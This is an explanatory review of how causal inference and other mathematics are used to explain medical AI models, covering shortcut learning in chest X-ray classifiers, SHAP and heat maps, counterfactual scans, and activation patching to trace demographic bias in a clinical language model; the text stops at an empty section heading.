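# Mathematical tools for explaining medical AI models: causal inference, topology, geometry and their results

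## What an explanation of a medical model must do, and what mathematics can add

A medical AI model is a computer program that takes patient data, such as a scan, a written report or blood results, and returns a diagnosis or a risk score. Many recent models are neural networks, which do not show the basis for their answers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain these answers. Its usual methods in medicine score the parts of the input by their importance, and they have drawn steady criticism. Researchers have also tried tools from causal inference, topology, differential and information geometry, stability theory, algebraic geometry and algorithmic information theory, some on patients' data and others so far only in theory or on small models.

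### A classifier that reads chest X-rays

A network that detects pneumothorax (a lung collapse that happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall) receives an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the results, which are called activations. Near the end, the activations form a single vector that represents the whole image, called the embedding (1,024 numbers in DenseNet-121, a common design). The last step, the classification head, turns the embedding into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights over thousands of labelled images until the scores agree with the labels, but it does not specify which part of the image a radiologist would use.

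*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that others had trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. He then labelled the test films for drains. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure hid the model's weaker performance on patients who had not yet been treated with one, and whose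 lives may depend on the diagnosis.

Newer models have the same problem. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which most pneumothorax cases had a drain and most other cases had none. Their DenseNet reached an AUROC of 0.995 on test images where drain and disease went together. Where only one of the two was present, it scored 0.226, which is much worse than guessing. Given a patient with an untreated pneumothorax and a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax, the network ranked the wrong patient higher about three times in four. Kina and Petersen created this correlation deliberately and used only 100 test images, so the results show how heavily a network can rely on such a shortcut, not how often hospital models do. They also tested foundation models, large pretrained image encoders that others reuse, which did better overall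 but still relied on the drain.

### LIME, SHAP and heat maps

The standard remedy is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction. For an X-ray, LIME hides random patches of the image, records the network's score each time, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Each patch's coefficient in the formula is its importance score.

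SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Let *v(S)* be the model's output when it has only the features in the set *S*, out of *n* features in all. The share of feature *i* is then

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

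where *N* is the full set of features. In words, it is the average change that the feature makes, over every order in which the features could arrive. Suppose the score is 0.10 with no information, 0.70 with only the drain, 0.40 with only the edge of the collapsed lung, and 0.90 with both. The drain adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its share is 0.55. The lung edge gets the average of 0.30 and 0.20, which is 0.25. The shares add up to 0.80, exactly the gap between 0.10 and 0.90. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up in this way, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. Their theorem is about dividing a model's output fairly. It has no bearing on the disease.

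Heat maps, or saliency maps, colour each part of an image by its importance to the model's output. Grad-CAM, a very common version, measures how strongly each group of activations in a late layer affects the score, adds the groups together, weighted by that effect, and lays the result over the X-ray.

### The model, the disease and the doctor

Suppose a heat map highlights the chest drain. If the map is correct, it shows that the model used the drain. It doesn't show whether a drain causes pneumothorax (it does not) or whether a doctor can act on the information. People often confuse these questions, and a simulation by Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, shows what goes wrong when they do.

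They simulated a population in which they knew every cause. Smoking raises blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Diabetes also causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. They then trained a model on 20,000 hospital patients from this population, giving it smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. The model predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.80 on separate data. SHAP ranked insulin as the most important feature and smoking as the least important, and it associated older age with lower predicted risk.

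SHAP had worked correctly. Insulin was a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis, smoking added little once the model had blood pressure, and among people already in hospital, the younger ones did have kidney disease more often. These results describe the model and the data accurately, but they mislead anyone who reads them as evidence about what causes kidney disease. A doctor who stopped a patient's insulin on this evidence would not prevent kidney disease and would probably do harm. Carriero and colleagues add that a simpler, transparent regression would not help, because it would contain the same correlations if fitted to the same data. They prefer to call SHAP output a description and to reserve "explanation" for causes. Most of the field uses "explanation" for a statement about the model, which probably accounts for some of the confusion.

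An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't identify a cause of the disease. For example, a hospital that learns its classifier relies on chest drains can decide not to use it on untreated patients.

Knowing what a model used also leaves open what it could have used. Kina and Petersen took their failed network and rescaled its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, leaving the network itself alone. The AUROC on the difficult images rose from 0.23 to 0.73, while on the easy ones it fell to the same 0.73. The rescaling brought in no new information from the image apart from the presence of a drain, so the network must already have held evidence about the lung. The classification head had let the drain outweigh it. (The correction works only if someone supplies the drain status of each new patient.)

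### Four tests

An explanation of a medical model should be faithful, stable under small changes, valid on new patients, and helpful to a clinician.

A faithful explanation matches what the model computes, whether or not a doctor finds it plausible. Plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that a heat map may highlight a lesion even though altering that region hardly changes the prediction. The usual check is to alter the highlighted region and measure the change in the model's score, but the result can depend on the kind of alteration. A black square over the lung, for example, may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A cruder check replaces the network's weights with random numbers. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) summarises research in which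 some heat maps barely change after this replacement, so those maps can hardly reflect what the network learned.

Stability means that two nearly identical X-rays with nearly identical scores should get nearly identical explanations. Heat maps often have poor repeatability. Stability can conflict with faithfulness, because if a slight change in the image switches the model's answer, a faithful explanation must change too.

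A pattern in the training hospital's data may not hold at another hospital, where doctors use drains differently or the machines come from another maker. So researchers have to check both the model and its explanations on patients from other places. A map can look plausible without revealing why a model generalises poorly.

An explanation helps a clinician if it improves their decisions, and only an experiment with clinicians can show whether it does. Approval in a survey is much weaker evidence. In at least one randomised study, explanations failed to offset the harm from a biased model.

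An explanation can pass one test and fail another. The heat map that highlights the drain is faithful and may be stable, even though the model fails at the next hospital. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, finds much the same weaknesses in current methods: instability, limited fidelity to the model and too little clinical validation. The philosopher Grote gives a reason to emphasise the tests involving new patients and clinicians. He argues that opacity in a medical model is a problem insofar as it threatens generalisation or the decisions that clinicians and machines make together.

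### The charge of false reassurance

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanations offer false reassurance about single patients. Oakden-Rayner was the radiologist who had found the chest drain problem, by going through the errors without a heat map. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) restate the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*: explanations may be useful for studying a model in general, but with a single patient the user often cannot tell whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. A heat map that highlights the upper lung is compatible with the model having detected either the edge of a collapsed lung or a tube lying across the lung. The doctor sees the collapsed lung, assumes that the model did too, and trusts the score more, without new grounds for doing so.

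The authors wanted thorough validation of models instead, but they did not want to abolish explanations. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* reports a talk in which Ghassemi recommended explanations for auditing and monitoring systems.

Later work on images has mostly supported the objection. After a study compared heat maps with human experts on chest X-rays, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* that the maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* applies the point to mental health.

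Cinà and colleagues accept the risk but think it applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. In a health record, each feature has a clear meaning. If SHAP highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense and report a suspicious case before the fault spreads. They also argue that developers could discard clinically implausible models before a trial.

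This reply is fair about what the features mean, but less convincing about whether doctors can judge a model by them. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, the model gave older patients a lower risk. Most doctors would take that for a mistake, yet the pattern was correct for the hospital where the model would be used. A doctor who judged models by plausibility would have rejected a working model and might have kept a faulty one whose pattern looked familiar. The 2021 objection therefore still stands for heat maps on single images and applies, though less strongly, to health records.

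### A definition in terms of symmetries

A more basic problem, according to Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), is that existing definitions of interpretability give no way to test for it or design for it. Their January position paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, proposes a definition based on symmetries, which are transformations that leave something unchanged. For example, flipping the sign of a number does not change its absolute value (*The Standard Interpretable Model*, 2026). Barbiero and colleagues call a model interpretable for a given user if it meets four conditions.

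- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's output. Formally, if *f* is the model, *h* the user's mental model, and *τ* a translation into the user's terms, then *τ(f(x)) = h(τ(x))* for every input *x*. Translating first and then predicting gives the same result as predicting first and then translating.
- Information invariance: a much shorter summary of the input keeps everything that matters for the output. Without such a summary nobody could check the previous condition, since even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰.
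- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean what the user's words mean. Translating "black" as "noir" preserves the set of black objects; translating it as "un" does not.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a class that the user can reason with. Someone who thinks only in weighted sums cannot simulate a model whose output is high when exactly one of two signs is present.

LIME and SHAP do not meet the definition because they work on the original input and do not guarantee a shorter summary. An unconstrained neural network for medical risk scores also fails, however accurate it is, wherever doctors require that a worse value never lower the risk.

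But the framework defines interpretability for a user, so a model can be interpretable and still be bad for patients. A short rule that predicts pneumothorax from a chest drain and one other visible sign could meet all four conditions, yet it would miss the patients who most need a diagnosis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises two further objections. The framework does not explain how breaking a symmetry makes an existing method fail in a concrete way, and researchers who prefer structure that humans find easy may overlook structure that drives the model's behaviour. Barbiero and colleagues themselves only hypothesise that the four conditions are sufficient, and they ask others to validate this.

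### Which mathematics answers which question

Grindrod's opinion piece of February 2026, *How and why mathematics will both underpin and lead the next generation*, calls explainability and robustness mathematical properties that one can analyse and prove. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* makes the more modest prediction that mathematics will increasingly be used to explain, after the fact, what researchers observe in trained networks. A proof needs a precise statement, and "why did the model give this output?" is too vague, so each area of mathematics replaces it with something narrower.

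| Area of mathematics | Question it can answer about a model |
|---|---|
| Causal inference | What would change the output? |
| Topology | How does the model group cases, and what shape do the data have? |
| Differential and information geometry | Which cases count as close to each other, and by what measure of distance? |
| Stability theory | How far can the output or the explanation move when the input changes slightly? |
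| Algebraic geometry | Which functions can a network of a given design compute, and how does it divide up its inputs? |
| Algorithmic information theory | How short can a description be and still reproduce the output? |

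## Causal inference: counterfactual images of X-rays, brain scans and skin lesions

A counterfactual is what the input or output would have been for the same patient if one named thing had been different. For a scan, it can be a picture, such as the patient's chest X-ray without the fluid around the lung. A counterfactual shows what would have to be different for a classifier's answer to change, while a heat map shows only which parts of the image influenced the classifier's answer.

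Strictly speaking, making a counterfactual image requires a model of how the patient's traits and diseases produce the scan. Researchers also make similar images without such a model, by altering the original until the classifier's output changes. Papers call both kinds "counterfactual".

### Three steps for one patient

A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved remainder:

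$$x_k := f_k(\mathrm{pa}_k,\,u_k).$$

Here pa*ₖ* (short for "parents") stands for the direct causes of *xₖ*, and the remainder *uₖ* stands for everything else that affects *xₖ*. The sign := means that changing a cause changes its effect, but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The models in this section also assume that the remainders are independent, so no hidden factor influences two variables.

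Suppose that one feature of a scan, *X*, follows the equation *X* = 2*D* + 0.1*A* + *U*, where *D* is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, *A* is age and *U* is the remainder. A 60-year-old with the disease has *X* = 8.5. A classifier reports the disease whenever *X* is above 7. To find out what it would have reported for this patient without the disease, one follows a procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

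1. Abduction: infer the remainder from what was observed. Since 8.5 = 2 + 6 + *U*, *U* is 0.5.
2. Action: set *D* to 0.
3. Prediction: recompute *X* with the same remainder. The result is 0 + 6 + 0.5 = 6.5.

This is below 7, so the classifier's output changes. Abduction ties the result to this patient. Without it, the result would only describe 60-year-olds without the disease in general, whose values of *X* would scatter around 6 if the remainders average zero.

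The same equation also shows a fault in the classifier. If the patient had been 40 and still had the disease, *X* would again have been 2 + 4 + 0.5 = 6.5, and the classifier would have missed the disease. A 20-year difference in age changes the score as much as the disease does. But this conclusion depends on the equation being correct. If age also makes the disease more likely, *D* has its own equation, and anyone who changes *A* has to recompute *D* before *X*.

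### Neural networks in place of the equations

Nobody can write down a formula for every pixel of a brain scan, so Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020), in *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, trained neural networks to serve as the causal model's equations. For single numbers, such as a volume, they used normalising flows, which are networks that can be inverted exactly, so abduction only requires running them backwards.

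Images are too large for that to be practical, so the team used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses the scan into a short code *z*, and the decoder rebuilds the scan from the code together with the patient's traits. The code, plus whatever fine detail the decoder fails to rebuild, plays the part of *U*. In the version that Pawlowski and colleagues used, the counterfactual scan is

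$$\tilde{x}=x+\big[\mu(z,\widetilde{\mathrm{pa}})-\mu(z,\mathrm{pa})\big],$$

where *μ* is the decoder's picture, pa the patient's real traits and p̃a the changed ones. The decoder draws the patient twice, with the real traits and with the changed ones, and the difference between the drawings is added to the real scan. The decoder's own pictures tend to be blurry, but the counterfactual keeps the detail of the original.

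They tried this on brain MRI scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their graph contained age, sex, brain volume, the volume of the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities in the middle of the brain) and the scan. When they increased a person's age, the brain in the generated scan shrank and the ventricles grew slightly, as expected. Changing the ventricle volume directly had a much more local effect and left the folds of the cortex unchanged.

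In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) replaced the single code with a hierarchy of codes and produced sharp 192×192-pixel images of brains and chests. They also found that changing a trait can have little effect on the decoder's output. If the code already contains the patient's sex, for example, a request for the same patient with the other sex may return nearly the same scan. To fix this, they trained a separate predictor for each trait, then fine-tuned the decoder until the predictor could recover the requested value from the new image.

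Both papers test the image generator, but neither uses it to audit a diagnostic classifier. Pawlowski and colleagues name explanation as a possible application. This would involve giving the classifier a real scan and a generated scan of the same patient without the disease, then comparing the scores.

### Checking a scan that nobody took

A patient either has the disease on the day of the scan or doesn't, so no one observes the true counterfactual. Researchers therefore check counterfactual images indirectly.

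One way to check counterfactual images is to use artificial data for which the right answer is known. Pawlowski and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that thicker strokes were also brighter. Because they had written the rule themselves, they knew what each digit would look like with thicker strokes. A model with the full causal graph, which linked thickness, brightness and the image, had an average error per pixel of 17.6. A second model left out the link from thickness to brightness, so it thickened the strokes without brightening them, and its error was 31.8. A third model, with no links to the image, changed nothing and had an error of 41.6.

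For real scans, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relied on two properties that every correct counterfactual must have. Composition means that changing nothing gives back the original image. Effectiveness means that a changed trait is visible in the result. For example, after a change of sex, a predictor should identify the new sex from the scan. On the brain scans, the predictor's AUROC for sex was about 0.82 before the fine-tuning and 0.99 after it. The average gap between the requested and predicted ventricle volume fell from about 3.9 to 1.8 millilitres, while the gap for age stayed at about 4.9 years.

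Some of these gains are to be expected, because the paper measures effectiveness with the same predictors that it uses to fine-tune the decoder. A decoder can learn to score well on a predictor without becoming more accurate about anatomy. Both checks can also miss the chest drain problem, because the predictor itself may be detecting the drain instead of the disease. A generator that added a drain and left the lung unchanged could then be rated as effective.

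The causal graph is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it can do so only for the variables it includes. For chest X-rays, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used the public MIMIC-CXR collection and assumed a graph with age, sex, race, one disease (pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs) and the image, with an arrow from age to the disease. The graph leaves out drains and scanner types. When someone removes the effusion from an image, the graph does not determine whether a drain stays, as part of the remainder, or vanishes with the disease.

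Pawlowski and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes there are no hidden common causes and requires data on every variable, and that any conclusion depends on the assumed model being correct. As a check, they suggest scanning the same person again a few years later and comparing the new scan with the counterfactual for age. The review *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes these methods as working within a known causal structure.

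Even a correct causal graph may not be enough to determine what a counterfactual image should look like. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that observational data almost never determine a unique distribution of counterfactual images. Different generators can reproduce the same observed images and still produce different counterfactuals for a given image.

The example above shows how this can happen. Suppose the remainder is distributed symmetrically around zero, and is added when the disease is present but subtracted when it is absent. The scans of sick and healthy patients would look the same as under the original equation, and the graph would not change. But the 60-year-old's counterfactual value would be 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 instead of 6.5. With a threshold of 7, the classifier changes its answer under both equations, but with a threshold of 6, it does so only under the new one. No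 number of additional scans could show which equation is right, so one has to assume something about how the remainder works.

### Images altered until the classifier changes its answer

To make the other kind of counterfactual image, a generator alters the original until the classifier gives a different answer, while keeping the image realistic and close to the original. In the worked example, this means lowering *X* from 8.5 to 6.9. This method needs no equation for *X*, and we cannot tell from the result whether a different disease status, age or remainder would have produced the new value.

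Sumedha Singla and colleagues introduced an influential version in 2020 and developed it further on chest X-rays in *Explaining the Black-Box Smoothly* (2023). Their generator raises or lowers the classifier's score step by step, so the viewer can see which features grow and which fade. Pawlowski and colleagues point out that the 2020 method does not model any causal structure. In *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues used StyleGAN, a generator whose internal code has directions that correspond to visible changes. They searched for directions that changed a chest X-ray classifier's output and had radiologists assess whether the explanations were clinically relevant.

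A question only about the classifier can be answered without a model of the patient, because the altered image is an input like any other and the classifier produces a different output for it. However, it would be a mistake to show the image to a patient as "your lung without the disease".

The harder problem is that a generator usually changes several things in an image at once. When the model's answer flips, the changes together were enough to flip it, but the flip doesn't show which of them mattered.

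### The audit of COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, many groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way, using the DenseNet-121 design, and investigated what the networks had learned.

They put together two data sets. The first followed the common practice of the time, combining films from two sources. Its 112,120 films without COVID-19 were the same ones used to train the pneumothorax model in the previous section, and its 408 films with COVID-19 came from an online collection gathered largely from figures in scientific publications. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. The second data set was meant to be fairer and used only films from the Valencia region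 of Spain, with 96,270 without COVID-19 from one hospital and 1,596 with it from several.

The networks reached AUROCs above 0.99 on new films from their own data set, but 0.70 and 0.76 on films from the other data set. The drop persisted with the fairer data set, with simpler networks, and when a film counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

Heat maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the laterality markers (the letters that show which side of the film is left or right), the corners of the image and the diaphragm. To find out what else separated the films, the team trained a CycleGAN, in which one generator makes negative films look positive and another does the reverse. Two further networks are trained to distinguish generated films from real ones, and a film that passes through both generators must come back nearly unchanged. The generators changed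 the opacity of the lungs, as the disease does, but they also added and removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered films to the new class.

The generators learned the difference between two sets of X-rays and were trained without the classifiers, so their images show what a classifier *could* use. To find out what the classifiers did use, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand, one feature at a time.

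The researchers took a film with COVID-19 and a film without it, and swapped their laterality markers, the letters at the edge of a film that indicate left or right. The network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a rise in probability from about one in a million to about one half. The positive film's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still left its probability at nearly 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect (*p* = 0.005 for the negative film and 0.001 for the positive one). In another test, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the film, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 films. The log odds rose by about 6.5, although the predicted probability of COVID-19 remained below 1%.

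The hand edits involve only a few films, but they are the most convincing part of the audit because the team changed only one thing and controlled for the act of pasting. The edits also required no causal model of the patient, because the team knew exactly what it had changed and the marker has no effect on the lungs.

The paper's wider conclusion, that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance, is more of an estimate. It combines the drop in performance on outside films with evidence that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. For example, patient positioning differed between positive and negative films in both data sets. If a shortcut also works at a new hospital, a test there will not reveal it, and a classifier can pass external validation by relying on it.

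DeGrave and colleagues published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, and later work has supported its conclusion. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable imaging models for COVID-19. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained small "detective" networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut, and checked whether they could separate positive from negative films. Image sharpness and contrast were enough to do so in COVIDx, an early open data set compiled by computer scientists, but not in three data sets curated by medical professionals. Researchers can run this check before training a classifier, but it finds only the shortcuts they have thought to look for.

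### Dermatologists describe what changed

Many changes in an image are harder to recognise than a laterality marker, and someone has to interpret them. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) asked dermatologists to do this for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. A generative model altered each skin image so that a classifier would give a different answer, and the dermatologists compared the versions and described the differences in medical terms.

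The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment within the lesion, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that uses it may behave differently in another clinic.

Such descriptions identify the feature that changed, which a heat map does not. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, suggests that the approach would also suit radiology and pathology.

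However, the dermatologists could only describe what the generator had changed. If darker lesions tended to appear in redder photographs in its training data, the generator might change both together, and the dermatologists would report both even if the classifier used only one. A hand edit like the marker swap could change one without the other. This is easy for the colour balance but would be much harder for the pigment pattern.

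Relying on experts is also slow. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* (2024) calls the need for experts to interpret the images a key limitation, and proposes explanations without images. It uses a list of medical concepts and a vision-language model, which is a network trained to match pictures with text. The method calculates how much each concept would have to change to switch the classifier's answer. The output is a list of concepts and amounts that a doctor can read at once. But the explanation depends on what the vision-language model has learned to associate with terms such as "opacity" or "enlarged heart", so that model's errors enter it too.

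More recent work has not settled how useful the counterfactual images are. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) explicitly takes the classifier's perspective, looking for causes of its output. It leaves open whether clinicians find the images useful for auditing models. (Studies of which explanations clinicians prefer are discussed later.) *When expertise fails*, a study of AI-generated images of the skin condition vitiligo, notes that the field still has no standard benchmarks for distinguishing biologically valid synthetic medical images from those that merely look plausible.

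### What makes a method causal

Some papers call methods "causal" when they only perturb the input, because the word sounds stronger than "correlational". *CausalX-Net* (Prakash, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a useful case because it describes its graph in enough detail to check.

CausalX-Net outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. Each patient has four kinds of scan, including T1, which shows anatomy; FLAIR, which highlights swelling; and T1CE, a T1 scan taken after injecting a contrast agent that makes active tumour appear bright. A structural causal model is attached to the network, with arrows running from the scans to the network's internal features, and from both to the label of each point in the brain (such as swelling or active tumour). The paper also describes Pearl's three steps.

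The tumour is not a variable in this graph. In a patient, swelling makes the FLAIR scan bright, so the causal arrow runs from swelling to scan. CausalX-Net has an arrow from FLAIR to swelling, on the grounds that brightness on FLAIR *indicates* swelling. That is a sound rule for reading a scan, but it describes evidence, and a label in a computer's output is not a cause or an effect of anything in the patient's brain. The remainders in the equations are likewise noise in the features and labels, whereas the remainder in a deep structural causal model represents the patient's individual anatomy.

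The main intervention confirms this reading. CausalX-Net sets the entire T1CE scan to zero, and the paper presents this as simulating the absence of contrast agent. But a patient who had not received the agent would still have a scan much like the ordinary T1 scan, and no patient would have a blank one. The test is what researchers usually call an ablation, which measures how much the network's output depends on one of its inputs.

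An ablation can still be informative, but Prakash and colleagues infer too much from theirs. In 25 of 30 cases, the active tumour disappeared from the output when T1CE was blank, and they conclude that the affected regions probably contained living tumour. But the network had learned from labelled scans to associate bright areas on T1CE with active tumour, so it would lose those areas without T1CE whether or not it had labelled them correctly.

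The figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When the team tested the network without T1CE, its Dice score for active tumour (the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 100% is perfect) fell only from 87.9% to 82.6%. If the active tumour had disappeared from most outputs, the score should have fallen much further. One possible reason is that the counterfactuals come from the attached causal model and the Dice scores from the main network. In that case, the explanations would describe the causal model, and their faithfulness to the main network would need a separate test.

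In the 30-case study, three neuroradiologists drew tumour outlines that matched the reference outlines better with CausalX-Net's maps than without them (a Dice score of 0.86 against 0.79). This may well be a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the maps are causal, since any map that traces the tumour's edge accurately could have the same effect. The paper's reference for Pearl's do-calculus, the rules for working out the effects of interventions, is a study of cognitive impairment after stroke.

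A reader can better judge what a "causal" method shows by checking whether its graph includes the disease and which variable the intervention sets. If the intervention sets pixels, a whole scan or activations inside the network (as with the clinical language model in the next section), the result describes the model. This can be exactly what an auditor needs, as the marker swap showed. A claim about the patient needs a graph and a generator that cover more than the model. To answer CausalX-Net's own question, the graph would have to include the tumour and the contrast agent as causes of the T1CE scan, and the generator would have to produce the scan that this patient would have had without the injection.

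## Causal inference: changing the activations of a clinical language model

A language model turns text into an answer through a long series of calculations, and anyone with the model's files can record and change each intermediate number, called an activation. This makes the network a structural causal model in which the researcher knows every equation, unlike with a patient. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run to see how the output changes.

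One use is to investigate bias. In 2024, Travis Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to invent vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with particular diseases. For rheumatoid arthritis, 97% of the invented patients were women, compared with about 66% of real patients. The vignettes show the exaggeration but not how it arises inside the model, and outsiders cannot access GPT-4's activations. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore studied an open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025).

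### Inserting "Male"

OLMo splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Ahsan and colleagues first asked the unaltered model for 1,000 vignettes of patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Women made up 98% of the patients in the vignettes, compared with about 64% in US studies. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and 76%.

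They then patched the model as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and save the MLP activation at the word "Male" in layer 18, near the middle of the network.
2. Start a new run with the request for a sarcoidosis vignette.
3. At layer 18, overwrite the MLP activation at the last token of the disease name with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and read the vignette.

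To choose the layer and the token, the team tried many combinations and gave each a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_*-p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives the patient's gender as "Male" without the patch, and *p*\* is the probability with it. The score is the share of the possible increase that the patch achieves. For example, if the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. Averaged over six diseases for which OLMo generates too many female patients, the score peaked at layer 18 and the last token of the disease name.

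At its natural size, the "Male" activation did not change the patients' gender, but multiplying it by two or more made every vignette describe a man. In one example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42, became Mr. John Smith, aged 45, who still had multiple sclerosis, high blood pressure and diabetes. The patched vignettes were about as predictable to a second language model as the originals, so the patch had not garbled the text.

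The source of the patch doesn't have to mention gender. The activation at "prostate", from a request about prostate cancer, also made every patient male once the team had enlarged it. The same activation worked outside medicine too, changing "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 test cases with sentences such as "The nurse was fired because". For the reverse change, the team used colon cancer, for which only 8% of OLMo's patients were women. An activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised this to 96% at its natural size and 100% at double size.

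The preeclampsia result is the more informative one. The model produces that activation itself at that strength, whereas a doubled activation may be unlike anything that occurs in ordinary use, and the network's reaction to it may reveal little about how it normally works. (The preeclampsia activation could, of course, carry information about pregnancy as well as gender.)

### Race and combinations of layers

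OLMo also exaggerated links between race and disease. Its sarcoidosis patients were 69% Black, compared with about 38% in American studies, and its hepatitis B patients were 74% Asian, compared with about 21%. Patches at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20 affected the patient's race, but patching a single layer changed race less reliably than it changed gender. Patching several neighbouring layers often worked better, and Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more spread out than information about gender.

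Patching several layers together can have a much larger or smaller effect than patching each one alone would suggest. For hepatitis B, 2% of the patients were Black before patching. Patching layer 4 alone raised this to 72%, but patching layers 3, 4 and 5 together raised it only to 8%. When the aim was a Hispanic patient, patching layer 19 alone left the share of Hispanic patients at 1%, while patching layers 18, 19 and 20 together raised it to 98%. A search that tests one layer at a time can therefore miss the effect of a combination.

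In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of interaction in GPT-2, a family of small, older language models. The joint effect of patching two components was often larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Testing every combination is impractical. The largest GPT-2 has 1,200 attention heads (the units that make up the attention parts), which already form about 719,000 pairs. It also has 76,800 MLP neurons.

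Yan and colleagues instead assign each component a number *m* between 0 and 1 and mix its two activations:

$$\bar h=(1-m)\,f(\bar g)+m\,h'$$

In this formula, *f*(*ḡ*) is what the component would compute in the current run and *h*′ is its activation from the other run. The activation is unpatched at *m* = 0 and fully replaced at *m* = 1. Because *m* can vary smoothly, the method can adjust *m* for all the components at once, much as training adjusts a network's weights. A penalty pushes each *m* towards 0 or 1 and keeps the number of patched components small. On one test of gender stereotypes, the method was 229 times faster than adding the best component one at a time and gave nearly the same result. It is not yet known what the method can find in a clinical model.

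### Depression risk, diagnosis and pronouns

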